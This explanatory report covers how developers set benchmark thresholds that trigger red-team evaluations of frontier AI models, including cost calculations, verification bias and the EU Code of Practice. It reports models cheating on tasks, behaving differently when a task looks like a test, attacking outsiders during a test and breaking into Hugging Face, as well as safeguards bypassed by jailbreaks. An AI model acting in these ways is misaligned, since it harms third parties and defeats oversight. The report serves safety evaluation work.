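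The cut-off is sensitive to the inputs. If waiting for the red team also delayed a release, and the delay cost $5 million, c would rise to $5.5 million and the cut-off to about 7%. A developer that can red-team without holding up other work can therefore justify many more evaluations.

A curve fitted to red-team findings estimates the chance of a finding, while p is the chance of a hazard, so the developer has to convert between them. If the red team finds 80% of hazards and the developer always acts on them, a 0.6% chance of a hazard corresponds to about a 0.5% chance of a finding. The developer should find the score at which the curve reaches 0.5%, without applying the 80% again. On the illustrative curve that score is about 7, so nearly every version like those 40 would go to the red team.

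### Flagship models and derived versions

With the same costs applied to the 100 versions, each missed hazard leads to an average of $80 million in losses that testing would have avoided.

| Policy (illustrative) | Red-team cost | Avoidable losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team all 100 | $50m | $0 | $50m |
| OR, independent errors | $13m | $32m | $45m |
| OR, errors correlated at 0.5 | $11m | $96m | $107m |
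| One test | $9m | $160m | $169m |
| AND, independent errors | $4m | $288m | $292m |

The OR rule does better than red-teaming all 100 versions only if the errors are close to independent, and then only slightly. With correlated errors, the best policy is to red-team them all. The benchmarks aren't accurate enough to clear models when one in ten is hazardous. Of the 83 versions that a single test clears, 2 (2.4%) are hazardous, which is about four times the cut-off.

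A benchmark helps decide whether to escalate only when its result could change the decision. With a 0.6% cut-off, a single test of this accuracy can change it only if the chance of a hazard before the test is between about 0.08% and 2.8%. Below that range, a red-team evaluation isn't justified even after a high score, and above it, the evaluation is justified even after a low one.

A flagship model, meaning a developer's newest and most capable, will usually be above the range. It may have abilities that no earlier model had, and many people will use it. If the chance of a hazard is 10% before the benchmark is run, a low score reduces it only to about 2.4%. The developer should red-team every flagship and use the benchmark scores to plan that testing.

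The case is different for intermediate and derived versions, such as snapshots saved during training, small updates, and copies fine-tuned for particular customers. Suppose a developer makes 200 of these a year and one is hazardous. Red-teaming all 200 would cost $100 million and avoid an expected loss of $80 million. Running the benchmark first would flag about 21 versions. Red-teaming only those would cost about $10 million and avoid an expected loss of $64 million, so the benchmark is well worth using in this case.

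The escalation threshold should therefore differ between the two groups. In the illustrative calibration set, 30% of versions had serious findings. If only 0.5% of derived versions would have one, a derived version is much less likely to have a serious finding than a calibration version with the same score. Adjusting the curve for this difference moves the threshold from about 7 to about 52. This assumes that hazardous versions have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and that harmless versions do too. A developer that used one threshold for both groups would either miss dangerous flagships or overwhelm the red team with minor updates.

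Not all derived versions of a model are low-risk. If a version has been fine-tuned on unchecked data or given new tools, the developer should assume a higher chance of a hazard before looking at its benchmark score.

### Thresholds based on capability or on estimated risk

The cost rule depends on an estimate of harm, and researchers disagree about how much to rely on such estimates. The dispute is mainly about when a model needs stronger safeguards, but it also affects the choice of an escalation threshold.

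Most companies use capability thresholds. The alternative is a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from other industries. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year.

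Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds. With them, a company can measure the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, which makes it easier to divide safety spending sensibly. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that capability thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect outside conditions, such as who might attack.

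Nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to estimate them for one step of a cyberattack. They told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI, then showed them five CyBench tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest its AI model could solve. The experts then discussed and revised their estimates.

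The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that had saturated CyBench. Only seven experts answered every question, and the team excluded two people's answers because they had misunderstood what they were being asked. Leading models have since saturated the benchmark, so this method would now give all of them the same wide range of 40–65%.

Estimating a whole attack this way takes far more work. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes risk models with tens of quantities, and experts must estimate each one for five levels of AI capability. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a company subject to a risk threshold has a reason to produce low estimates. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

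The cost rule applies much the same idea to escalation by using estimated harm to choose a benchmark score. Ziosi and colleagues would probably object to putting a dollar value on L. They argue that cost–benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety decisions made under great uncertainty and to harms that are hard to quantify.

The objection is much stronger against using the rule to approve a release than against using it to order more testing. If a flagship has a 3% chance of being hazardous, the rule calls for a red-team evaluation at any value of L above about $21 million. A developer doesn't need to know whether a successful attack would cost $100 million or $10 billion, because both are above that threshold. The estimate matters more when a developer uses it to justify not testing. The developer should then use a high value of L and have someone outside the product team check it.

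### Few models, close relatives and uncertain verdicts

Calibrating the threshold requires red-team results from many models, and red-teaming is too expensive to produce them quickly. Small samples can suggest patterns that aren't there. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared how often models correctly judged harmless behaviour to be harmless with how well they avoided carrying out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but 0.02 across 18 models.

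The problem is worst at low scores, where the cost rule needs the most precision. None of the eight illustrative versions that scored below 20 had a serious finding, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 31%. The curve gives 0.7% at a score of 10 only because logistic regression assumes a particular shape. The developer would need about 480 clean results to confirm a rate below 0.6% with no other evidence.

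No developer is likely to have that many, so statistics alone can't justify a very low threshold. The developer also needs an argument, backed by strong elicitation, that the model lacks an ability necessary for the harm. Developers could also pool their results if they ran the benchmark the same way and agreed on what counts as a serious finding.

Many of the models will also be closely related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that both answered incorrectly chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

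If related versions of a model also get similar red-team results, 20 versions may provide much less evidence than 20 unrelated models would. For example, if the versions come from four families of five and results within a family correlate at 0.8, they provide about as much evidence as five unrelated models.

Developers can test for this problem by fitting the curve to all but one family and checking how well it predicts the one left out. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) did something similar with ordinary benchmark scores, using some benchmarks to predict the rest. On most datasets, the predictions were worse for a left-out family. Their quality also varied widely between families. On one dataset, the method explained 87% of the variation in one family's scores and 32% in another's. A developer with a new model architecture should therefore not assume that a curve fitted to its older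 models still applies.

The red team's verdicts are uncertain too. If the team finds only 80% of hazards, a true rate of 10% will look like 8%, and the developer can correct for that. Correction is harder when the team misses hazards more often in some models than in others. If it often misses hazards in models that recognise tests, those models will look safe in the calibration data, and the curve will underestimate the risk from similar models later. A second team could re-examine a sample of models to measure how often verdicts differ.

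Red teams can also report hazards that aren't real. If they did so for 5% of harmless models, and each false report caused a delay costing $10 million, the cut-off in the earlier example would roughly double, to about 1.2%.

### Misses that nobody sees

Once the developer starts using the threshold, the red team examines only the models above it. In the example with 100 versions and one test, the red team examines 17 versions and, if it makes no mistakes, confirms 8 hazards. It never examines the other 83, 2 of which are hazardous. From its records, the developer would calculate a sensitivity of 100%, because the benchmark flagged every known hazard, but the true figure is 80%.

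Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with an invented example in which 500 people have a cancer scan. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of whom have a biopsy, and 50 of those turn out to have cancer. It looks normal in the other 400, 40 of whom have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer.

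Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if 5 in every 40 people with normal scans have cancer, there should be about 50 cancers among all 400. By the same reasoning, about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans should have cancer. The scan therefore detected only about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

This correction is possible only because some people with normal scans had biopsies. The equivalent for AI is to red-team some models below the escalation threshold, chosen at random. If staff choose the models that worry them, the results won't represent the rest.

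A developer can't reliably estimate how many hazards the threshold misses from a few audits. If it audited 10 of the 83 versions at random, it would have only a 23% chance of including at least one of the two missed hazards. Even if all ten audits were clean, as many as a quarter of the versions below the threshold could plausibly be hazardous. Cronin and Vickers found that the corrected figures are also unstable when the number of known misses is small. In their example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 people would raise the scan's estimated sensitivity from 77% to 87%.

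Audits become more informative as they accumulate over the years, and the developer can learn more from each one by auditing a larger share of the versions just below the threshold, where hazards are more likely. In the example, it might audit 11 of the 33 highest-scoring versions below the threshold and 5 of the other 50. Each hazard found would represent about three hazards in the first group or about ten in the second. The 16 audits would cost $8 million. They would also be worth running just to catch hazardous versions, because versions that pass a single test still have a 2.4% chance of being hazardous.

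The initial calibration can avoid the bias altogether if the red team examines models at every score. Older models are useful for this because testing them doesn't delay a release.

### Sizing the safety margin and recalibrating

The size of the safety margin should depend on where the threshold came from. As an illustration, suppose specialists judge that danger begins at a benchmark score of 60, scores are accurate to within 6 points, and better prompts and tools have typically added 10 points in the year after a release. The developer should then start red-teaming at about 44. A threshold taken from a calibrated curve already accounts for ordinary measurement error, because the developer fitted the curve to imperfect scores. In that case, the developer should subtract only the 10 points for later improvement, which would lower the threshold for derived versions from 52 to 42.

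Raman and colleagues suggest comparing the upper end of a result's confidence interval, not just the average, with the threshold. If the interval includes the threshold, evaluators should collect more data. When deciding whether to escalate, they could instead send the model to the red team.

The Berkeley researchers want wider margins for open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw one after release. They suggest, for example, a limit halfway to the level of a human expert. That margin is useful only on tests where models are still well behind experts. On the Virology Capabilities Test, half the experts' average is about 11%, which today's leading models far exceed.

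A margin also allows for dangers that tests detect late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this delay. They assume that evaluators can rank tests by the level of danger each one detects, and that a test may fail to detect an ability the AI model has. When a model has only just crossed a threshold, few tests can reveal it, so the crossing is easy to miss. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of detecting the crossing is:

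1 − e<sup>−r × distance</sup>

Here r is the sensitivity of the tests, and distance is how far the model is past the threshold. With an illustrative r of 0.1 per point, evaluators have a 39% chance of noticing when the model is 5 points past the threshold and a 95% chance when it is 30 points past. To be 95% sure of a warning before a model reaches a danger level of 60, they would need to set the threshold at 30. If the tests were more sensitive, with an r of 0.3, a margin of 10 points would be enough.

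The threshold will go out of date, however carefully a developer sets it. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used AI judges to predict the abilities of newer models by comparing records of how models solved old benchmark tasks. In tests on earlier periods, the method's predictions failed in early 2025, when reasoning models appeared, and the older judges underestimated those models. A curve fitted to one generation of models could likewise fail on the next.

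A developer should recalibrate the threshold on a fixed schedule, and sooner if it introduces a new type of model, changes the benchmark or its tools, or finds a hazard in a random audit. Each time, it should retest a few older models for comparison. If a long series of red-team evaluations of models just above the threshold finds nothing serious, the developer may be able to raise the threshold. But it should first check that the red team's methods have kept up, because outdated methods would also find nothing.

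## What a triggered red-team evaluation does

After a benchmark score triggers a red-team evaluation, the developer still has to choose the testers and decide which versions of the model to give them and what they most need to find out. A team with three weeks can't test everything, so the benchmark results should guide those choices.

### Testers and verdicts

Most large developers keep the people who assess models separate from those who build them, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and some bring in outside specialists for complex cases. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute among the outside testers of GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. OpenAI also had independent labs examine the model's deception, hacking ability and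 ability to plan laboratory work.

Testers report what they found, and someone else usually decides what to do about it. At Anthropic, specialists write up the evidence, colleagues comment on it, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. This arrangement partly protects testers from the pressure of a release date.

Agreeing on a scoring scheme in advance makes it harder to skew the result afterwards. Biology and chemistry experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 rated each attack scenario on two scales that Anthropic had defined beforehand. One measured how useful the model was, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights few experts could offer). The other measured whether the resulting plan would work, from 0 (fundamental errors in several steps) to 3 (a motivated expert could carry it out largely as written). Both scales are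 necessary because a model can save an expert a lot of time on a plan that would still fail.

The evaluation may confirm a dangerous capability, rule it out, or leave the question open. If the question remains open, the developer should act as if the model has the capability. Anthropic does this for help with known chemical and biological weapons. Since it applies the matching safeguards anyway, it may spend less effort determining whether a model has crossed the threshold.

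### Access, versions and time

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort outside testers' access into three levels and suggest when each might be suitable.

| Access | What testers can do | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | A minor update or a low-risk model |
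| Grey-box | Also fine-tune the model on their own data and see the probabilities behind its choice of words | A significant jump in capability |
| White-box | Also examine and alter the model's internal activity | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

With black-box access, the result depends heavily on which prompts the testers try. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses. Deeper access makes it easier for company secrets to leak, but testers can work through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers.

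Testers usually need more than one version of the model. A helpful-only version gives a better measure of ability than the finished product, but it doesn't show what an ordinary user could get. Outside testers of GPT-5 had access to the model with its normal filters, the model with the filters off, and a version without safety training.

The model may also change before a long test finishes. Anthropic ran the expert sessions and uplift trial for Mythos Preview on an earlier snapshot, then used automated benchmarks to check that the released model had comparable abilities. The Frontier Model Forum warns that methods for tracking such changes are not yet reliable, so developers should allow a margin for abilities gained after the snapshot.

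According to the Forum, a detailed assessment of a model near a capability threshold takes a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if early findings need follow-up. Charnock and colleagues argue, however, that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems, because they lack the time to design new tests, build tools or rerun failed attempts.

### Choosing tests from the benchmark results

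| Benchmark result | What the red team needs to find out | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| High capability, low propensity | How far the ability goes, and whether safeguards hold | Expert probing, long agent tasks, uplift trials, safeguard testing |
| Both high | Also what leads the model to misbehave | The same tests plus behavioural investigation, with limits on internal use |
| Low capability, high propensity | Why the model misbehaves, and whether it would still do so with more ability | Behavioural investigation now, and a retest when capability rises |

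For a capable model that appears well behaved, the red team starts with stronger elicitation. In expert probing, specialists take the model through a realistic project and look for where its advice would help or mislead an attacker. The project can be a harmless one with similar demands. In one exercise for Mythos 5.1, five biologists with PhDs, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an invented crop disease. Independent graders then compared the plans of plant-disease specialists with those of general microbiologists to see whether the model could make up for missing expertise.

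Long agent tasks show whether a model can carry out many steps by itself. The result depends on the computing budget and on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and tracks its work. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK test of hacking ability in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the score was a lower limit on the model's ability.

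OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attempt costs $50 and works 2% of the time, a success costs about $2,500 on average, which many criminals could afford. Testers must also read the transcripts, because models sometimes cheat. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once reviewers stopped counting successes achieved by cheating.

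The result of an uplift trial depends on who takes part. Zhang proposes that evaluators first describe the attacker they have in mind, including the attacker's skills, money, organisation and time. This would help them decide, for example, whether to allow a model 5 attempts at a task or 100. Experts can also disagree about the same model. Two chemists thought Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0 for usefulness. Because trials are expensive, the Frontier Model Forum suggests running them periodically on representative models instead of before every release.

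Safeguard testing uses the version of the model that customers would get. Testers should mount the strongest attack a realistic adversary could carry out, because safeguards that stop simple jailbreaks may still fail against stronger ones. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found one method that bypassed the safeguards on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. A benchmark of older jailbreaks could have missed that method.

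The red team should also check whether the low propensity score is genuine, because a model may behave better when a task looks like a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, checked GPT-5.5 for a related problem, deliberate underperformance, in a setup suggesting that high scores might block the model's release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those runs its reasoning showed signs of treating the task as a possible alignment test. OpenAI considers the good behaviour reassuring but treats these signs as a reason for caution.

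### When the model also misbehaves

If both scores are high, the red team also needs to find out what leads the model to misbehave. After Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders during the UK institute's July test, Järviniemi and colleagues built simulated copies of the situation and compared the model's actions in them with its answers to questions about them. The model often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. So telling the model more clearly which targets are real would probably not be enough to stop the attacks.

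There is less agreement on how to run these investigations than on how to test capability. OpenAI's playbook leaves open how outside testers should assess propensity, and notes that a harness that lets a model work for longer may also change how it misbehaves.

The evaluation itself can be dangerous when a model is both capable and badly behaved. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The developer should also limit who inside the company can use the model until safeguards and monitoring are in place.

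In February 2026, Anthropic delayed wide internal use of Mythos Preview for a 24-hour review. According to *Section 4a*, specialists ran about 12 assessments in parallel and found no coherent harmful goals, but they missed the most concerning behaviours. When a model's capability and propensity scores are both high, limits on its use should therefore stay in place until the full investigation is finished.

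When a model has low capability but high propensity, a smaller team can work out which instructions, tools or kinds of pressure produce the bad behaviour, and the developer can try to correct it with further training. This doesn't require an uplift trial or weeks of a hacking specialist's time. The team should keep its test scenarios and rerun them whenever the model gets new tools, more training or a noticeably higher capability score. If the behaviour is still there, the lower capability cut-off for badly behaved models applies.

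### How findings return to the benchmarks

If a red team finds a failure and the developer only fixes that model, the next model may fail in the same way without anyone noticing. To turn a confirmed failure into benchmark items, the developer can:

1. Rebuild the situation in a simulation and check that the failure recurs.
2. Remove details that don't affect the result, and write several variants.
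3. Write a scoring rule that a computer can apply, and compare its results with the red team's judgements.
4. Keep some variants out of training, so that a later model can't pass by remembering them.

Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations show why this is worthwhile. The researchers built them to explain one model's behaviour in one incident, but found similar results when they ran them on models from other companies. Items based on dangerous biology or unpublished software flaws would have to stay private.

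Benchmark and red-team results sometimes conflict. Red-teamers may find that a model with a low score is dangerous, or that several with high scores are harmless. The developer should first look for a source of error, such as refusals, leaked answers, cheating or a task that was impossible to complete. If nothing explains the conflict, the developer should use the new results to recalibrate the escalation threshold.

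The benchmark may also be flawed. Anthropic plans to stop reporting a test of whether models can design DNA that evades safety screening. The test's automatic scorer may pass designs that would not work and reject some that would, so the scores may be a poor measure of real danger.

A verdict of "harmless" is also worth recording, along with the model version, its benchmark scores, the tools and budget the testers used, and the safeguards in place. Evaluators can then rely on that verdict when they assess a similar model. In July 2026, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Opus 5 as very low, partly because it was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which already had that rating, and showed no new concerning behaviour.

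By September, however, Anthropic had raised its assessment of this risk from very low to low because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. The record should therefore list every later model that relies on a verdict, so the developer knows which ones to reconsider if the verdict changes.

### Cost, staff and access

*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026) reports that some outside testers were getting days with a model instead of weeks. They often shared one connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit. Larger tests were also using more and more computing power.

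miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected published testing times up to April 2026, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results. The list covers only cases where someone disclosed the time, so it may not be typical.

| Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
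| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

A short testing window can leave the developer without an assessment. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time.

Harder tests are expensive to build. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a version of CyBench, a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive told Axios that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At one flaw per task, matching the original benchmark's 40 tasks would cost $2 million to $4 million, or four to eight times the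 illustrative cost used earlier for an entire red-team evaluation.

Developers choose whether to admit outside testers, so money can't solve the access problem. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators have to maintain good relations with the companies, and he attributes the short testing windows and limited access to that dependence. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes a case where a government institute was left out, although it had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

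Governments can also restrict access. The Trump administration asked US developers not to give the UK institute new models before release, but had reversed the request by October 2026, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The US finalised its own voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government had not published it.

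Developers can make better use of a short testing window by agreeing terms with testers and setting up secure access before a model is ready. Charnock and colleagues also suggest appointing one employee to coordinate the work. If no testing team is free, the developer should delay the release, or limit it and add precautionary safeguards. Raising the escalation threshold would shorten the queue, but it would hide the shortage of testers rather than fix it.

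### Whether testing should start during training

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that external deployment "is just no longer the important barrier for harm". A capable model could do damage during training or in the developer's own tests, as OpenAI's models did in July when they broke into Hugging Face. Testing just before release would come too late to prevent such damage.

Early testing matters less for some kinds of misuse. The Frontier Model Forum points out that attackers with few resources generally need a model to be widely available, so developers can test for misuse by them closer to release. Deception and independent action by the model can matter much sooner, as can abilities that would interest a sophisticated group capable of stealing the model during training.

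Early results are also harder to interpret. A partly trained model may do badly on a benchmark simply because it hasn't yet learned to follow instructions, and researchers can't reliably predict its final abilities from an early snapshot. Red-teaming every snapshot would use up specialists' time on versions nobody will release.

A workable compromise is to run inexpensive checks throughout training and call in the red team when a check shows an unexpected jump. One such check measures how well the model predicts the next word in scientific or technical text, which works before the model can take an ordinary test. The red team would look first for misconduct and hacking ability, before the developer gave the model powerful tools or made it widely available to staff. It would leave most misuse and safeguard tests until the end of training, when it could test the version the developer intends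 to release.

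## Quick tests and full assessments in the EU Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a similar arrangement for developers that offer models in the EU. Developers run quick tests throughout a model's life and assess it more deeply when the results warrant it. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and it lets developers decide which results are serious enough to require a deeper assessment.

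### Which models the duties cover

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law's text as of 27 July 2026, a model belongs to this group if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The criterion is general ability relative to other models, so a model could meet it without being able to help anyone build a weapon, and the threshold rises whenever a developer releases a stronger model.

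The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A developer can contest this by showing that the model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

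*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research service, argues that a capability test alone will miss some dangerous models. It proposes a "dual-trigger" system that also uses benchmarks of harmful propensities. Every general-purpose model would get inexpensive capability tests and checks for manipulation and loss of control. At this first stage, a model would generally need further testing if it reached the capability threshold or raised a red flag. The proposal is not the Commission's position.

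### Legal standing and enforcement

The duties are legally binding, but the Code is voluntary. A developer that does not sign it must show another way that it complies with the Act. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, however. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

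The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). For models already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

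According to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), the AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response.

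The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the law mainly delayed some requirements, simplified duties for smaller organisations and widened the bans on harmful uses such as non-consensual sexual deepfakes. It did not postpone the start of enforcement for general-purpose models.

### From a trigger point to a full assessment

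Measure 1.1 of the Code requires each developer to write a safety framework that describes and justifies its "trigger points", the points at which it will run quick tests. Measure 1.2 requires the developer to run these "lighter-touch model evaluations". A developer can define trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power the model uses to answer, or the tools available to it. For example, it might test a model every four weeks and again before giving staff access. Automated benchmarks are enough for these tests, which do not have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations.

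An event triggers the quick tests. Depending on the results, the developer then broadens or deepens its assessment or starts a full one. Monitoring after release and reports of serious incidents can also prompt these steps. The Code gives no numerical cut-off for when to escalate and does not name a benchmark, so the developer has to choose its own threshold.

A full assessment has four steps. The developer identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and repeats the process. The evaluations must include open-ended testing, with elicitation at least as good as relevant attackers could achieve. They must also test whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning, to the extent that the decision depends on those safeguards. The Code lists red-teaming as one possible method, but a developer could hardly meet these requirements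 without something very similar.

Testers must also have enough time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods. All four outside tests listed earlier were shorter.

A developer must complete a full assessment before putting any covered model on the EU market, however low the model's quick-test scores are. This is consistent with the earlier cost calculation, which supported red-teaming every flagship. The score-based trigger therefore matters mostly during development, when it can lead to deeper testing sooner, and after release.

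### Risk tiers and the role of propensity

Measure 4.1 covers how developers decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must define "systemic risk tiers" for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The framework must describe the safeguards each tier would require, so a tier is a kind of capability threshold.

Each tier must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not reached. Developers must define tiers by capabilities, but the tiers "may additionally incorporate model propensities", risk estimates or other suitable measures. For instance, a developer could define a loss-of-control tier as the ability to break into a well-defended server combined with ignoring explicit limits in more than 1% of runs, but could not define it by how often the model ignores limits alone.

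For misuse, such a tier would have the same flaw as the AND rule. The Code does not forbid it, but the developer would have to justify how the tier keeps the risk acceptable.

The capability requirement applies to tiers, not to the decision to start a deeper assessment. Quick tests can measure propensity, and Measure 1.2 allows a developer to make that decision because of a bad propensity score alone. A signatory could therefore adopt the capability-first rule described earlier, including its lower cut-off for models with bad propensity scores.

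When developers compare a model with their tiers, they must leave a safety margin that accounts for later gains in capability, weaknesses in the tests such as poor elicitation, and the chance that safeguards will fail. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin. The margin in the earlier example allowed only for measurement error and later improvement, so a developer whose decision also relied on safeguards would need a wider one.

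### Models similar to one already assessed

The Code has a formal version of the relative capability assessment. For each risk, a developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
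- It scores no higher on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from negligible error and small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- It has no known difference in capabilities, propensities, tools or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

Propensity also matters here because of the third condition. A model that matched the reference model on every hacking test but ignored instructions much more often could fail to qualify.

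Under the exemption, the developer must still assess the model before release, but it doesn't need independent outside evaluators. It also has fewer duties to give outsiders access after release, update its report and publish a summary.

The Code partly addresses saturation by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks. It does less about small gains that add up over several versions, because it does not expressly prevent a model that qualified by comparison from becoming the reference for the next one. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

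### What reopens an assessment

The Act's drafters expected that some abilities would become clear only after release, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a law firm's copy of one of the Act's explanatory notes. Measure 7.6 of the Code therefore requires a developer to repeat the full process and update its report to the AI Office if it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The examples include:

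- a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or tools, for instance after further training
- a material change in how people use the model or which products include it
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- new evidence that the original tests were a poor guide to real behaviour, or much better test methods.

Under the third example, an incident at one company can reopen another company's assessment. After the Hugging Face break-in, a developer with a model similar to OpenAI's would have had to consider whether its own case for safety was still valid.

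If a developer deliberately changes a released model in a way that affects the case for the model's safety, the developer must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version. If a new assessment is needed for another reason, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish it. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is due in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly safe.

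### One model from training to release

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) compares three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval is the cheapest. It shows the model the sections of code containing planted flaws, so failure is informative but success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work, but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers more flaws, is highly realistic and appears to be the most expensive. The paper suggests that a regulator might require HonestCyberEval first and move to the others if signs of higher risk emerge.

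A hypothetical developer could use the same sequence. All the scores and dates here are invented.

1. **March.** Training passes 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a trigger point in the developer's framework. The model solves 10% of the HonestCyberEval tasks. It mostly fails even when shown where to look, so training continues.
2. **May.** At the next trigger point, 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the model solves 65%. The developer has chosen 50% as its escalation threshold. In a propensity test, the model ignores explicit limits in 8% of runs, up from 2% in March.
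3. **June.** The developer restricts staff access and runs BountyBench, on which the model scores 35%. The next risk tier begins at 45%, but the safety margin is 15 points, so the developer treats the model as having reached the tier and starts a full assessment.
4. **July and August.** Outside evaluators spend 20 business days with the finished model and a helpful-only version. They run CyberGym, investigate why the model ignores limits, and find a way past its filters. The developer decides that the risk is not acceptable, strengthens the filters, retrains the model and repeats the assessment.
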